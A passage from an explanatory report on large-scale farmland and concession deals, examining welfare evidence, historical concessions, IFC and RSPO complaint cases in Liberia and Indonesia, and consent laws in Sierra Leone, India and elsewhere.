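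Workers can also lose money they have already earned. Nzanguila Ba (2026), in *Former SENHUILE employees and accounting agents*, reports that former workers on a 20,000-hectare farm in northern Senegal say they are owed almost two years' wages. A labour court had allowed them to start recovering the first seven months' pay.

Studies of household income rarely include failed projects, because researchers usually survey places where a plantation is operating. The published evidence may therefore omit many of the worst outcomes, as well as cases where an investor left and little changed.

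### A small positive average and a negative verdict

*The Impact of Large-Scale Agricultural Investments on Welfare and Livelihoods* (Akalu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined estimates from 37 studies and found that local people's welfare improved by an average of 0.043 standard deviations. That would move a household from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd if welfare followed a bell curve. Hofman and colleagues found a loss nine times as large around Addax.

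Lay and colleagues concluded that land deals had mostly failed to deliver the promised rural development, and expected their effect on poverty in sub-Saharan Africa to be very limited or harmful. An average gain of 0.043 is also very limited and falls far short of what investors and governments promised, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Still, one is slightly positive and the other clearly negative, and there are several possible reasons for this.

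The choice of comparison group can greatly change a study's estimate of how a plantation affects incomes. Suppose a plantation raises the incomes of 40% of households by 0.3 standard deviations, because they get jobs, and lowers the incomes of the other 60% by the same amount. The community's average income falls by 0.06 standard deviations, but a study that compares workers with their neighbours will report a gain of 0.6, because it adds the neighbours' loss to the workers' gain. If many of the 37 studies measured the effect on workers or contract farmers, their average is weak evidence about the whole community.

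The average effect also depends on which crops and countries were studied. An average over studies gives no extra weight to the crops that cover the most land, so a study of vegetables in Senegal could count as much as one of a vast oil palm concession. Akalu and colleagues found that the effect varied between countries but was positive in most. Lay and colleagues accept that deals did some good in Indonesia and Laos but put more weight on disappointing results from Africa.

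The two groups also measured different things. The meta-analysis covers outcomes such as income, assets and food security, while Lay and colleagues also considered lost land rights, broken promises and damage to forests and water. A family might have a better roof and a mobile phone after selling its claim to the land. In a survey of assets, the roof and phone would count as gains, but the lost claim might not appear.

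Publication bias could push the average in either direction. Researchers are more likely to write up a clear result than an ambiguous one. A funder may prefer good news about a project it supported, while studies by campaigners may have the opposite bias. Akalu and colleagues discuss this problem, but no statistical correction can recover results from failed plantations that nobody surveyed.

Akalu and colleagues drew different lessons from the same estimate at two conferences. At a World Bank land conference, they presented the results as support for government policies that promote large investments. For the International Association of Agricultural Economists, they wrote only that such investments have the potential to help. The second reading seems more reasonable, because an average this close to zero is a poor reason to approve a particular project, especially when the effects differ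 so much between places.

### United Fruit, Java and the Congo

Most household studies cover ten years or less, while many leases last fifty years. Historical concessions offer some evidence on longer-term effects, but they operated under very different laws and technologies.

The United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, held a large concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) used census data from 1973 to 2011 to compare places just inside and just outside a stretch of the concession's boundary that did not follow differences in the land. This method, a geographic regression discontinuity, assumes that neighbouring places would have developed in much the same way without the boundary.

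Households inside United Fruit's former concession had better housing, sanitation and education than those outside it, and were about 26% less likely to be poor. The gap narrowed only slowly after the company left. Company documents suggest the gap arose because United Fruit, struggling to attract and keep workers, spent heavily on housing, hospitals and schools. In the study's economic model, workers benefit more when they can easily move elsewhere, because a company has less need to treat people well if they cannot leave.

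From the 1830s, the Dutch colonial government in Java forced villagers to grow sugar cane for nearby factories under its Cultivation System. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2020) compares the areas around these factories with other places where the Dutch could have built one. The areas near the old factories are now richer and more industrial, with better roads and more educated residents. The paper also compares villages on either side of the lines that determined who had to grow cane. The villages that had to grow it had more schools and more village-owned land, and their residents are still better educated.

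Rubber concessions in the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, had the opposite effect. Around 1900, companies there used extreme violence to make villagers collect wild rubber, and relied on local chiefs to enforce their demands. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) compares people on either side of the concession borders, which colonial officials had drawn arbitrarily. People inside the former concessions now have less education, less wealth and worse health. Their chiefs are less likely to have been elected and provide fewer public services. But the people are more trusting and more willing to share income, perhaps because they had to rely on one another.

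All three comparisons are between neighbouring places, which limits what we can learn from them about a whole country. A sugar factory might have drawn traders and skilled workers away from the next district, widening the gap between the two without making Java richer overall. The people living near an old factory today may also be descended from migrants who came for the work, rather than from the villagers who had to grow the cane.

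### Outside options, lasting infrastructure and coercion

Results tend to be better where people could turn down a bad job. In Costa Rica, they could work elsewhere. For a farming family, the most important alternative to plantation work may be its own land. Many Indonesian smallholders could grow oil palm themselves, and Senegal's vegetable farms needed many workers but relatively little land. When a company takes most of a village's fields, people lose the harvest and then have to accept whatever wage the company offers.

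A tight labour market is good for workers but can hurt farmers who need to hire them, as it seems to have done around Addax. Scheduling the plantation's busiest season after local planting would help, if the crop allows it. If it doesn't, a smaller plantation or a gradual start would give farmers more time to adjust.

Infrastructure can outlast the investor if other people and businesses can use it. A road that connects a village to a market remains useful after a plantation closes, but an irrigation system designed for one company's cane may not be. Few modern deals are recorded as having left much infrastructure of either kind. Lay and colleagues found reports of completed infrastructure in just 7% of concluded deals, although many deals had no information on it. In a study of 296 deals in Laos, investors had wholly or partly failed to deliver promised roads, schools or water systems in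 almost half of the relevant cases.

Investments that rely on coercion can still bring lasting growth, as they did in Java. Forced labour there left factories, transport links and schools, whereas in the Congo it left weaker local government and little that people could use. But the comparison does not show that coercion helped, because the Dutch might have achieved the same growth by building the factories and paying farmers properly for their cane. The villagers forced to grow the cane bore the hardship, while many of the gains went to people who lived there generations later.

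## Voluntary codes, lender rules and certification

A company that leases land abroad often needs a loan to plant it and a buyer for the crop. Lenders and buyers can set conditions that the host government does not, such as paying replacement cost or obtaining consent. These conditions help local people only if someone applies them, they change the deal, and the change lasts.

The main examples for farmland are a set of UN guidelines from 2012, the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), and the certification scheme of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). The IFC is the World Bank Group's lender to private companies. The RSPO's members include growers, manufacturers, banks and campaign groups. Carbon-offset projects have their own certification standards.

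| Scheme | Who should follow it | What starts a check | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN guidelines | Governments and investors, by choice | Nothing | No official body checks single deals | No penalty |
| IFC standards | Companies that IFC finances | A loan application, or a complaint | IFC staff; a complaints office checks IFC | IFC can withhold money or, after a complaint, write an action plan |
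| RSPO | Member companies | A request for certification, or a complaint | Auditors paid by the grower; a complaints panel | A stop-work order, suspension or expulsion |
| Carbon standards | Developers who want to sell credits | A request to register a project or issue credits | Auditors paid by the developer | The standard can refuse to issue credits |

### Guidelines without a penalty

The UN's food and agriculture agency produced the Voluntary Guidelines on the Responsible Governance of Tenure, which the Committee on World Food Security, a UN forum, endorsed in 2012. Governments that follow them recognise customary as well as registered rights, consult people in good faith before approving an investment, and make sure anyone who loses land gets fair and prompt compensation, but people have no way to file a complaint under the guidelines.

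*Little progress in practice* (Anseeuw, Bourgoin and Harding, 2022) tested African land deals against these guidelines and found 78% of them unsatisfactory. It matched 16 types of information in the Land Matrix with 18 articles of the guidelines, gave each deal points for each article and converted the average to a score out of 100. The unsatisfactory deals scored below 50, and almost 20% of all the deals scored zero. The average for the 23 countries was 32.8, and only Gabon, South Africa and Zambia exceeded 50. Local people had given full consent to 2.5% of the deals.

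Many of these scores rest on very little information, as only 7.7% of deals had data on more than half of the 16 items. A deal scores zero if the only thing on record is that nobody consulted the village, even if the company later paid generously. In an earlier version of the exercise, Lay and colleagues gave almost a third of deals a zero. Both versions use data from 2020, so the lower share of zeros in the later version does not mean that practice improved.

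The scores also don't show whether the guidelines had any effect. By 2013, investors had already signed for about nine-tenths of the farmland they held under contract in 2020, so the guidelines probably came too late to influence most of their deals. A better test would compare similar deals from before and after 2012. There is evidence that few deals met the guidelines, but no evidence that the guidelines changed any deal. Their main influence has probably been through governments that used them to review their land laws.

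### A rubber plantation and its lender

A company that borrows from IFC promises in the loan contract to meet its performance standards. These include paying replacement cost for lost land and crops and helping people restore their livelihoods. IFC's own policy requires it to assess a project's risks before lending and to supervise the borrower afterwards. Many commercial banks apply the same standards to large project loans under an agreement called the Equator Principles.

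People who believe an IFC project has harmed them can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The CAO can mediate if both sides agree, or investigate whether IFC followed its own rules. It cannot order IFC or the borrower to pay anyone.

In 2008, IFC approved a $10 million loan to the Salala Rubber Corporation in Liberia to restore and expand a plantation. The company belonged to Socfin, a plantation group based in Luxembourg. In May 2019, four Liberian organisations complained to CAO, IFC's complaints office, on behalf of 22 communities, according to CAO's case record, *Liberia*. They alleged forced eviction, lost livelihoods, water pollution, sexual violence and threats. The company refused mediation because it doubted CAO's impartiality, so the case went to investigation.

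Salala finished repaying the loan in March 2020, on schedule and six months before the investigation began. CAO reported in December 2023 that IFC had paid out the loan without properly assessing the risks, had not ensured that the project had broad community support, and had failed to use its powers as a lender. It also found harm, or signs of harm, related to compensation, land acquisition, sexual violence, water quality and working conditions.

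IFC should have responded within 50 business days, as Mongabay's *No justice in sight for World Bank project affected communities in Liberia* (2025) reported, but its board did not approve an action plan until March 2025. By then, Socfin had sold the plantation to a Liberian company, Jeety Rubber. The plan was also much weaker than what CAO had recommended. IFC's *Second Management Progress Report on Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2026) lists the two side by side:

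| Problem | What CAO recommended | What IFC agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low payments for crops | Raise past payments to full replacement cost and pay the difference | Review how the company handles crop claims and suggest improvements |
| Sexual violence | Set up a claims process with counselling, health care, legal help and, where appropriate, money | Fund health services, livelihood support and psychosocial activities |
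| Old land claims | Commission an independent assessment | Advise the company on a procedure for handling claims |
| Conflict with communities | Find a mediator acceptable to both sides | Review the company's policies and train its staff |

IFC could fund the health and livelihood programmes itself, but most of its other commitments depended on the new owner's cooperation. In February 2026, it was still studying whether the plan was feasible, and mentioned safety concerns after violent protests at the plantation in 2024. Mongabay's *Second progress report shows little action on World Bank redress plan* (2026) found little evidence that IFC had delivered any of the main commitments. A member of a local support group said nobody had consulted the communities. Socfin said it had completed its own separate action plan in 2025.

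By early 2025 the Salala case had run longer than any other since CAO opened in 1999. But its main weakness could affect any loan: IFC did not apply its standards properly before it paid out the money, when it had the most influence. The loan lasted 12 years, while a plantation lease can last 50. Almost seven years after they complained, the communities had official findings in their favour but little or nothing from IFC to make up for their losses.

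### Golden Veroleum and the palm oil scheme

RSPO certifies plantations that meet its criteria on consent, land rights, labour and forests. Some food and soap manufacturers pay extra for certified oil or refuse to buy any other kind. Local people can file a complaint against a member company even if none of its plantations is certified yet.

Golden Veroleum Liberia, which the palm oil group Golden Agri-Resources controls, arrived in south-eastern Liberia in 2010. In October 2012, the Liberian organisation Green Advocates complained on behalf of the Butaw Kru people that the company had cleared land without their consent. RSPO's complaints panel issued a stop order that December, according to *A-Bloteh v. Golden Veroleum Liberia*, a case summary by the human rights network ESCR-Net. The company did not comply with the panel's directions, and RSPO sent several missions to Liberia, including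 a team of independent experts in 2017.

RSPO's *Complaints Panel's decision on the Golden Veroleum Liberia's (GVL) Complaints* (2018) upheld most of the allegations against the company. In Butaw, people had signed an agreement largely because they wanted to free neighbours who faced charges after a riot, because the company promised to rehire 900 dismissed workers, or because officials told them they had to. The company had also used coercion to get them to withdraw their complaint. In another area, riot police attended the signing. The panel accepted that the police may have come to protect senior officials, but counted their presence as a breach because villagers had felt intimidated.

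In Tarjuowon district, the company signed an agreement before it had finished mapping more than half of the 22 settlements. People in one town, Jacksonville, signed away further claims in September 2013. Eleven weeks later, the company repeated its mapping there because of concerns about the first attempt, so people could not have known exactly what they were giving up when they signed. Members of the Blogbo community, who had left their villages during the civil war, claimed about 2,000 hectares nearby, but the company put all the customary land in that area at 74 hectares.

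The panel gave Golden Veroleum three months to map the disputed land again, this time with representatives the communities had chosen. It allowed six months for an independent expert to lead talks on new terms. It also ordered the company to stop work on disputed land, including construction of a mill, and recommended that it keep the affected workers on its payroll. If the company missed the deadlines, RSPO could suspend or expel it.

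Golden Veroleum appealed and lost on 13 July 2018. A week later, it announced that it was leaving RSPO. The board eventually ruled that a member could not suspend itself and that the company still had to follow the panel's instructions.

RSPO's *Complaints Panel Minutes of Meeting* (2025) records a final directive in the case on 13 June 2025. RSPO ended its monitoring and lifted the stop-work order that month. In the Sustainable Development Institute's *Public Letter to Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil* (2025), 71 organisations asked RSPO to reverse the decision. They wrote that the company had not renegotiated its agreements with affected communities or restored the 1,000 hectares of valuable forest that another standards body found it had destroyed. Liberian groups had also told RSPO, in the Civil Society Oil Palm Working Group's *Request to Revert Final Directive and Closure on Pre-CAP/2012/09/PR*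 (2025), that most of the 2018 decision had still not been carried out.

These groups have campaigned against the company for years, and RSPO presumably took a more favourable view of its progress. But relations are still poor. According to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), communities in Grand Kru County boycotted talks with Golden Veroleum in October 2026, accusing it of breaking an agreement to appoint local managers.

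RSPO did more than IFC did at Salala, because it could intervene while the company was still expanding. The stop-work order was probably its most useful remedy, and the campaign to keep it suggests local groups thought it was protecting their land. But that protection lasted only as long as RSPO kept the order in place, and the order ended before several communities had the new agreements it was supposed to secure.

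### When leaving is cheaper than complying

Salim Ivomas Pratama, an Indonesian grower owned by the food company Indofood, did leave RSPO. In November 2018, RSPO ordered it to correct its practices. The company resigned in February 2019, and RSPO accepted the resignation, which ended a two-year investigation, according to TheInsiderStories' *PT Salim Ivomas Pratama Tbk Withdraws RSPO Memberships*.

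A certificate gives a company a financial reason to comply only if losing it would cost more than complying. Suppose a grower sells 50,000 tonnes of certified oil a year and earns an extra $20 a tonne, or $1 million. If respecting a village's refusal means giving up 1,000 hectares that would each earn $500 a year in profit, the grower loses $500,000 a year but is still better off staying in the scheme. If it means giving up 3,000 hectares, the grower would be $500,000 a year better off leaving.

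Golden Veroleum Liberia had no RSPO certificate to lose. In its *RSPO Annual Communication of Progress 2024*, the company said it planned to obtain its first in 2026 and blamed the unresolved complaint for the delay. The complaint therefore hurt the company, which could not sell certified oil in the meantime, but not enough to get the dispute settled quickly.

### Hidden owners

A company can also stay in a scheme while keeping its worst plantations out of it. RSPO members are supposed to declare all the plantation companies they control. But a family that owns a certified company could buy a second plantation business through a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders cannot easily find out who owns the shares. The second business could then take land without consent while the first sells certified oil. RSPO's auditors would never visit the second plantation, and its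 neighbours could not use the complaints system unless someone showed that a member controlled it. A lender that checks only the company receiving its loan could also miss the connection.

In March 2021, campaign groups alleged that First Resources, a palm oil company listed in Singapore, secretly controlled three other businesses. One of these, Ciliandry Anky Abadi, had for two years cleared more forest for palm oil than any other company in Indonesia, according to an analysis cited in Mongabay's *RSPO sparks NGO outrage for dismissing complaint over alleged shadow companies* (2025).

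The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) took more than four years to dismiss the complaint against First Resources. According to a company filing described in MT Newswires' *RSPO Upholds Decision Clearing First Resources from Breach of Rules* (2025), RSPO's appeals panel upheld the dismissal in December 2025, along with a three-month suspension over disclosure that required no corrective action. In its response to the allegations, First Resources says RSPO rejected them after an independent investigation.

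In Forest Peoples Programme's *Civil society organisations call for reform of RSPO membership rules*, 11 groups argue that the ruling reassures companies that they can keep their certificates while undeclared affiliates carry on as before. Even if the groups are wrong about First Resources, they may be right about the rules, because proving control may require records that offshore jurisdictions keep private. RSPO could shift the burden of proof by treating companies that share managers, addresses or family owners as one group unless the member shows that they are independent.

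### Firms that need a reputable buyer

Defenders of standards can reply that many firms would lose too much by leaving a certification scheme. Golden Agri-Resources had much more to lose than its Liberian subsidiary, because it already sold certified oil. In May 2015, the complaints panel barred the company from acquiring or developing any new areas until it dealt with a complaint about its expansion in Indonesian Borneo, as Scoop's *Expansion by Indonesia's largest palm oil company frozen* (2015) reported. Ten years later, one of its subsidiaries was still asking the panel for permission before taking steps towards new planting.

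The campaigners who brought the 2015 complaint have acknowledged progress. Forest Peoples Programme's *Golden Veroleum Liberia says see you later to the RSPO* (2018) gave RSPO "huge credit" for strengthening its complaints system and condemning a member. RSPO's *Assurance Standing Committee MoM* (2025) records its own assessment that communities in Liberia now better understand their right to consent and how to complain.

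There is some evidence of wider effects, but mainly on forests. By May 2018, RSPO members produced 19% of the world's palm oil under the scheme. Aberystwyth University's *Liberia's largest palm oil producer pulls out of sustainability roundtable* (2018) cites research that linked certification to a 33% reduction in deforestation in Indonesia, but notes that global data on land grabbing are hard to find. Companies that join may also have behaved better than others before joining. A domestic investor that borrows from a local bank and sells to less demanding buyers may never come under these rules.

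### Carbon standards

Carbon projects should be an easier case for certification. A palm oil company can sell uncertified oil, but few companies will buy a carbon credit unless a recognised standard has approved the project. A standard could therefore require consent and fair revenue sharing before any credits are issued.

In their October 2025 review, Kubitza and colleagues found that the main standards do not make full use of this power. All the standards they examined mention consultation and free, prior and informed consent, but the requirements are weak. Many also lack clear guidance on benefit sharing, so developers can largely decide what to offer. Verra's Verified Carbon Standard covers almost three-quarters of the projects, some of which also have a second certificate with better protection for local people.

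*Delivering data to the debate* (Bourgoin, Espinosa Rincón and Rivera, 2025) reports that developers of two Verra-registered projects in Indonesia sought consent only once and often dealt only with village heads, leaving out other people who used the land. Complaints procedures were missing or poorly understood. Two projects cannot represent all 183 in the review, but Verra's standard does not require a negotiated benefit-sharing agreement for any of them.

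This would be easier to fix than IFC's problem at Salala, because a developer sells credits in batches over many years and an auditor has to verify the emissions savings before each batch. Verra could use the same visits to check that villagers still consent and have received their share, and withhold the next batch if either condition is not met.

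## Binding law, registered land rights, legal help and limits on deals

Unlike a lender's or certifier's rules, a law can bind every investor for the whole length of a lease. But the government that enforces it often wants the project to go ahead. Cotula notes in *Land and land-based investment governance* that many African countries have strengthened customary land rights since the 1990s while promoting large-scale investment.

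### Sierra Leone's 60% rule

In Sierra Leone, a chiefdom council could once lease out a family's fields without the family's agreement, as three councils did when they leased land to Addax. Parliament's *Customary Land Rights Act, 2022* gave that decision to the families. An investor now needs written free, prior and informed consent from at least 60% of the adults in the family that owns the land, and the head of the family cannot sign alone. The Act also voids any custom that stops women from owning or inheriting land.

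The Act seems to count men's and women's signatures together. In a family of ten men and ten women, twelve signatures would be enough, so the men and two of the women could lease out land that the other eight women farm. Tenants from outside the family have no vote, though the investor must compensate lawful occupiers for any disturbance.

The rule is looser for land that a whole community owns. The Act accepts "a fair representation" of the community at a meeting, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Whose land is it anyway* reported that 60% of the adults must consent there too. The Act does not define "a fair representation", so an official might decide that 19 people, the number who attended the meeting in Inhambane, were enough.

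Other parts of the Act would have helped the landowners near Makeni. A lease must include regular increases for inflation and must bind any new owner of the company. The investor has to disclose its business plan before talks begin. If the land is not registered, the talks must stop until it is.

The village of Ngovokpahun, in the east, has already gained from the new rules. According to Namati's *The Historic Signature That Validates the New Land Laws*, an Italian farming company had paid no rent there for more than two years. The families ended its lease and negotiated a new one with another firm, One More Seed. The rent rose from $5 to $15 an acre and the landowners' share from 50% to 90%, so they will get $13.50 an acre instead of $2.50 if the firm pays in full. Namati helped draft the law and advised the village, so it has an interest in calling the case a success. The Italian company's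 president was also willing to renegotiate.

The Act did much less for landowners at Kasafoni, in the north, where the government wanted the iron ore. A 2024 regulation gave a state mining company exclusive control of the deposit. In June 2025, three paramount chiefs told parliament that this violated the 2022 Act and that their communities had already leased the land to the Gento Group, a Sierra Leonean company (Kef-Ranger, *Widespread Rejection in Dansogoia, Sambaia & Diang Over Kasafoni Land Disagreement*).

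That August, the finance minister led a delegation to the three chiefdoms and signed 49-year leases for a combined rent of $200,000 a year. Sierra Leone's Ministry of Information and Civic Education stated in *SLMMDMC Signs Land Lease Agreements with Three Chiefdoms* that the landowners had welcomed the leases and consented in writing. In *Kasafoni Land Dispute Deepens as Government Signs Parallel Concession Agreements*, Foday Moriba Conteh reported that masked soldiers and armed police were present in one chiefdom, where hundreds of landowners refused to meet the minister. The delegation then held closed-door talks there with the chief and his council.

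Conteh's article is sympathetic to Gento, whose own lease may not have had every family's consent. But the ministry's announcement does not give the number of adults in each family who signed. It also mentions an option to renew for 25 years, while the Act allows no more than 21 for a commercial lease of family land. According to Kef's *Gento Group Officially Relinquishes Kasafoni Land to Government for Development*, Gento gave up its claim within a week.

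Part of the problem is Sierra Leone's separate mining law, passed in 2022. *Laws of the land* (Kurien and Bracher, 2025), a submission by church and civil society groups to a UN human rights review, points out that this law is unclear about consent. The law also gives landowners only 70% of the surface rent from a large mine.

The new land institutions are still incomplete. With World Bank support, the government began to map and register customary land in four districts in 2022. Three years into the six-year programme, Kurien and Bracher found that many residents distrusted the village land committees, and that committees in some districts were not yet working. Only 34% of the women in one survey had taken part in a local decision about land. If officials enforce the rule against negotiating over unregistered land, families in most of the country will have to wait for registration even if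 they want an investor, but if officials ignore it, families will be bargaining over unmapped land.

### India's consent rule and the ways around it

India's 2013 act, which introduced the compensation formula described earlier, requires consent from 80% of landowners when the state acquires land for a private project and 70% for a public-private partnership. It requires no consent for the government's own projects. Tenants and labourers do not count towards either threshold, though they may qualify for help with resettlement.

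The state must also commission a social impact assessment, which examines who would lose land or work and whether the project serves a public purpose. Officials hold a public hearing, and an expert group then reviews the assessment. The group can recommend dropping the project, but the government can go ahead anyway.

One of the act's clearest effects was on older acquisitions. As Ghose (2015) explains in *LARR (Amendment) Bill, 2015 as passed by Lok Sabha*, the act applied if the state had set compensation at least five years earlier but had not taken the land or had not paid. In 2014, the Supreme Court used this clause to cancel the acquisition of about 44 acres in Pune, because the city had deposited the money in a government treasury instead of paying the owners. Many other landowners then won similar cases. In 2020, a larger bench of the Court overruled the Pune decision, and an old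 acquisition now lapses only if the state has neither taken possession nor paid.

The national government soon tried to weaken the act. In December 2014 it issued an ordinance that removed the consent rule for five kinds of project, including industrial corridors and rural infrastructure, and let officials exempt them from impact assessment. The lower house of parliament passed a bill to make the changes permanent, but the upper house did not pass it.

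State governments then made similar changes. A state law can override a national one on some subjects if India's president approves it. By late 2018 seven states had used their own laws to bypass the act, according to Down To Earth's *'State govts acquire land by subverting rights and bending the law'*. The Mumbai–Ahmedabad high-speed railway crosses 192 villages in Gujarat, one of the seven. A farmers' leader there said officials had neither sought the village assemblies' consent nor carried out an impact assessment.

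Officials could also follow the act in form only. In Jharkhand, the impact assessment for an Adani coal power station recorded that landowners had agreed by a show of hands, although the act requires written consent. Landowners complained that they had received two or three days' notice of hearings instead of three weeks.

Buying land directly is another way to avoid the act. Maharashtra offers owners 25% more than the act's compensation if they sell by negotiation. This can be a good deal for an owner who is free to refuse, but a private sale has no public hearing and gives tenants no say. Bar and Bench's *Rocky Road Behind and Ahead* describes middlemen in Chhattisgarh who got sale deeds from about 100 landowners by lying to them or forging their signatures.

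Land pooling gives owners a smaller developed plot in exchange for their farmland. For Amaravati, the planned capital of Andhra Pradesh, farmers offered 13,354 hectares. Down To Earth reports that the terms were 1,000 square yards of residential land and 450 of commercial land for each acre. An acre is 4,840 square yards, so an owner got back 30% of the area. Leaving aside the annual payments the state also promised, for the owner to break even, the new plot had to be worth 3.3 times as much per square yard as the farmland. To match the fourfold payment available for some rural land under the 2013 act, it had to be worth more than 13 times as much.

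The farmers were therefore betting that the state would build the city. A new state government halted the project in 2019, and construction resumed in earnest only after another change of government in 2024. Tenant farmers got nothing from the scheme, according to BehanBox's *'Distributing Land Like Candy'*.

Protest has sometimes protected farmland when the law did not. Karnataka planned to use a state industrial law to take 1,777 acres of farmland near Bengaluru's airport for an aerospace park. In July 2025, after long protests, the chief minister dropped the plan and promised to take only land that farmers offered, as The Week reported in *Karnataka CM drops final notification to acquire 1,777 acres near Kempegowda airport* (2025). Weeks later, landowners in two villages received notices covering 439 acres, according to South First's *Karnataka makes U-turn on Devanahalli aerospace project*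 (2025). The News Minute found in *KIADB land notices trigger fear among Devanahalli farmers again* that the government had never formally cancelled the original notification to acquire the land.

In December 2025, an Indian parliamentary committee concluded that officials often treated village consent as a formality. PRS Legislative Research's *Land Acquisition, Rehabilitation and Resettlement Act, 2013* summarises the committee's proposals, which include a village veto and binding impact assessments. These would help where the act applies, but would do little about direct purchases or the 13 other laws, including those on railways and highways, that let the state take land without either safeguard.

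### Does registration prevent bad deals or make sales easier?

Registering community land creates a map and a named owner, which makes it harder to claim that the land is empty. It also makes the land easier to lease, because an investor knows who must sign.

Liberia's Land Rights Act of 2018 recognises communities as owners of their customary land even before they have a deed. To get a deed, a community defines its membership, adopts bylaws, elects a land committee, agrees its boundaries with its neighbours and has the land surveyed. But concessions granted before the Act, including Golden Veroleum's, remain in force.

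In 2023, the Liberian government negotiated a draft contract that would have given Blue Carbon, a company from the United Arab Emirates, the carbon rights to about a million hectares, roughly a tenth of the country, for 30 years. Much of this was customary land whose owners had not been consulted. Campaigners objected that the deal would break the 2018 law, and the deal stalled. The law had not stopped officials from offering the land, but it gave campaigners a strong argument. The election of a new president may have contributed as much as the law to stalling the deal.

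Communities also tend to take longer than companies to obtain formal land rights. *The Scramble for Land Rights* (World Resources Institute, 2018) compared procedures in 15 countries and found that a community could wait decades for a title, while companies often secured land within a few years. In Mozambique, the law recognizes a community's land right without registration, but officials still listed occupied land as unoccupied.

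The better statistical evidence concerns forests. Blackman and colleagues (2017) found that forest clearing in Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon fell by more than three-quarters around the time a community received its title. In Brazil, BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found that formalising Indigenous land rights had no clear effect on deforestation. Neither study measured whether titled communities received fewer or better offers from investors.

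For *Implementation of Community Land Protection and the National Land Policy*, Ryan, Conteh and colleagues visited 17 communities in Sierra Leone that had taken part in land mapping projects. People in 16 of them were pleased to have clear boundaries, and many thought disputes had become less common. Some said they now understood what their land was worth and would be better prepared if a company came. The study had no comparison group. Women knew more about their rights but often could not exercise them. Several people volunteered the size of their family's land, but no women did.

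Mapping helped in Ngovokpahun, where the families suspected that the company had mismeasured the leased area. A joint survey settled the acreage before they discussed the new rent.

Turning customary land into formal leases made it easier to take in Papua New Guinea, where customary owners hold nearly all the land. Between 2003 and 2011 the government nominally leased more than 5 million hectares from them, then leased most of it to companies. An official inquiry examined 42 of these leases, and the prime minister told parliament that only four had proper landowner consent and a viable project. Registration seems safest where the owners must still agree separately to each deal, as under Sierra Leone's new law.

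### Paralegals and courts

Paralegals are local people with basic legal training who help villagers use the law without hiring a lawyer. This can mean simply telling a family that it does not have to sign a land deal.

Namati's *Sierra Leone* describes a meeting at which officials and senior security officers told residents to sign a 50-year lease on 19,871 acres that they had never seen. A paralegal, Fatmata Fouard-Kanu, demanded an explanation and was briefly detained. After another meeting, the government agency agreed to revisit the lease and retrain its staff. This is encouraging because the officials clearly wanted the deal, but agreeing to revisit the lease does not guarantee better terms.

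Knight and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Community Lands and Resources*, randomly assigned communities in Liberia, Uganda and Mozambique to receive legal education, a paralegal's support, full help from lawyers or only basic information. In Liberia and Uganda, communities with paralegals got further in documenting their land than all the others, including those with lawyers, possibly because they had to do more of the work themselves and so settled more of their own disputes.

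In a separate randomised trial in Liberia, Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi (2013) found that people offered a paralegal's help were more satisfied with the outcome of their disputes and had better access to food. Most of the disputes were about matters such as debt and child support. Both trials are good evidence that paralegals are useful, but neither measured the terms of a land deal.

Communities may need to go to court when negotiation fails. In 2010 a British-owned company, Sierra Leone Agriculture, leased 41,582 hectares in the Port Loko district and promised 8,000 jobs, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Using legal empowerment to fight exploitative land investors in Sierra Leone*. In 2018 the High Court ordered bailiffs to return all the land and told the company to pay its overdue rent, Namati reported in *Court orders Sierra Leone Agriculture to return land & pay damages* (2018).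 The ruling could not guarantee that later tenants would treat the landowners better. The villagers who protested in 2025 over unpaid rent from an agroforestry firm live in Maconteh, which is part of the chiefdom that signed the 2010 lease.

A court can also refuse to hear the people most affected. In 2019, property owners in Kono district sued Koidu Limited, a diamond company, over displacement and inadequate compensation. Kurien and Bracher report that the plaintiffs' lawyers spent years tracing the company's owners through offshore trusts. In 2022 the High Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not signed the mining lease. They appealed, and in July 2025 the Court of Appeal froze the company's assets, but no court had yet ruled on their losses.

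India's best-known reversal was at Singur, in West Bengal, where the state acquired about 1,000 acres in 2006 for a Tata Motors car factory. Protests drove Tata away two years later. In 2016 the Supreme Court cancelled the acquisition and ordered the state to return the land. According to a later judgment by the Supreme Court of India (2025), it did so because officials had rejected farmers' objections without properly considering them, and because the acquisition had displaced poor farm workers who could not afford to challenge it. By 2016, though, concrete and rubble covered some of the fields. An arbitration panel later ordered a state agency to pay Tata about 7.7 billion rupees plus interest, at public expense.

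### Moratoria, size ceilings and foreign ownership

In May 2012, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, suspended new land concessions for plantations and ordered a review of existing ones. Student volunteers measured the plots people were farming so that the farmers could receive titles. The state granted far fewer concessions in the following years and cancelled or reduced dozens of old ones. Rubber prices were also falling, so investors might have lost interest anyway.

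The government used a large loophole in the moratorium to keep approving concessions that it said it had already agreed to in principle. The students generally avoided land in dispute with a company, so the families most at risk of eviction were the least likely to get a title.

In 2011, Indonesia began a moratorium on new concessions in primary forest and peatland. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) found that by 2018 the protected dryland forest had at most 0.65% more forest cover than similar areas outside the moratorium, and they found no clear effect on peatland. The moratorium did not cancel existing concessions, so companies could keep clearing land they already held.

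Sierra Leone's parliament capped the land one investor can take at 15,000 hectares for an initial farm deal, 10,000 for a mine and 5,000 for most other investments. An investor can get more after using nearly all of its first site, if it has kept to its lease and the community agrees. This would have prevented an initial lease as large as Addax's, but most of the implemented deals in Dries's study were far below the cap.

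Companies can evade a limit on landholding by splitting a purchase, as Ly Yong Phat's two adjoining concessions in Cambodia showed. Colombia limits how much former state land one owner may accumulate, to keep it for family farmers. Oxfam's *Divide and Purchase* (2013) found that the American grain trader Cargill had acquired more than 52,000 hectares in Colombia between 2010 and 2012 through 36 shell companies, each of which stayed within the limit. A limit needs to apply to the combined holdings of everyone under the same control, which requires a public record of who owns each company.

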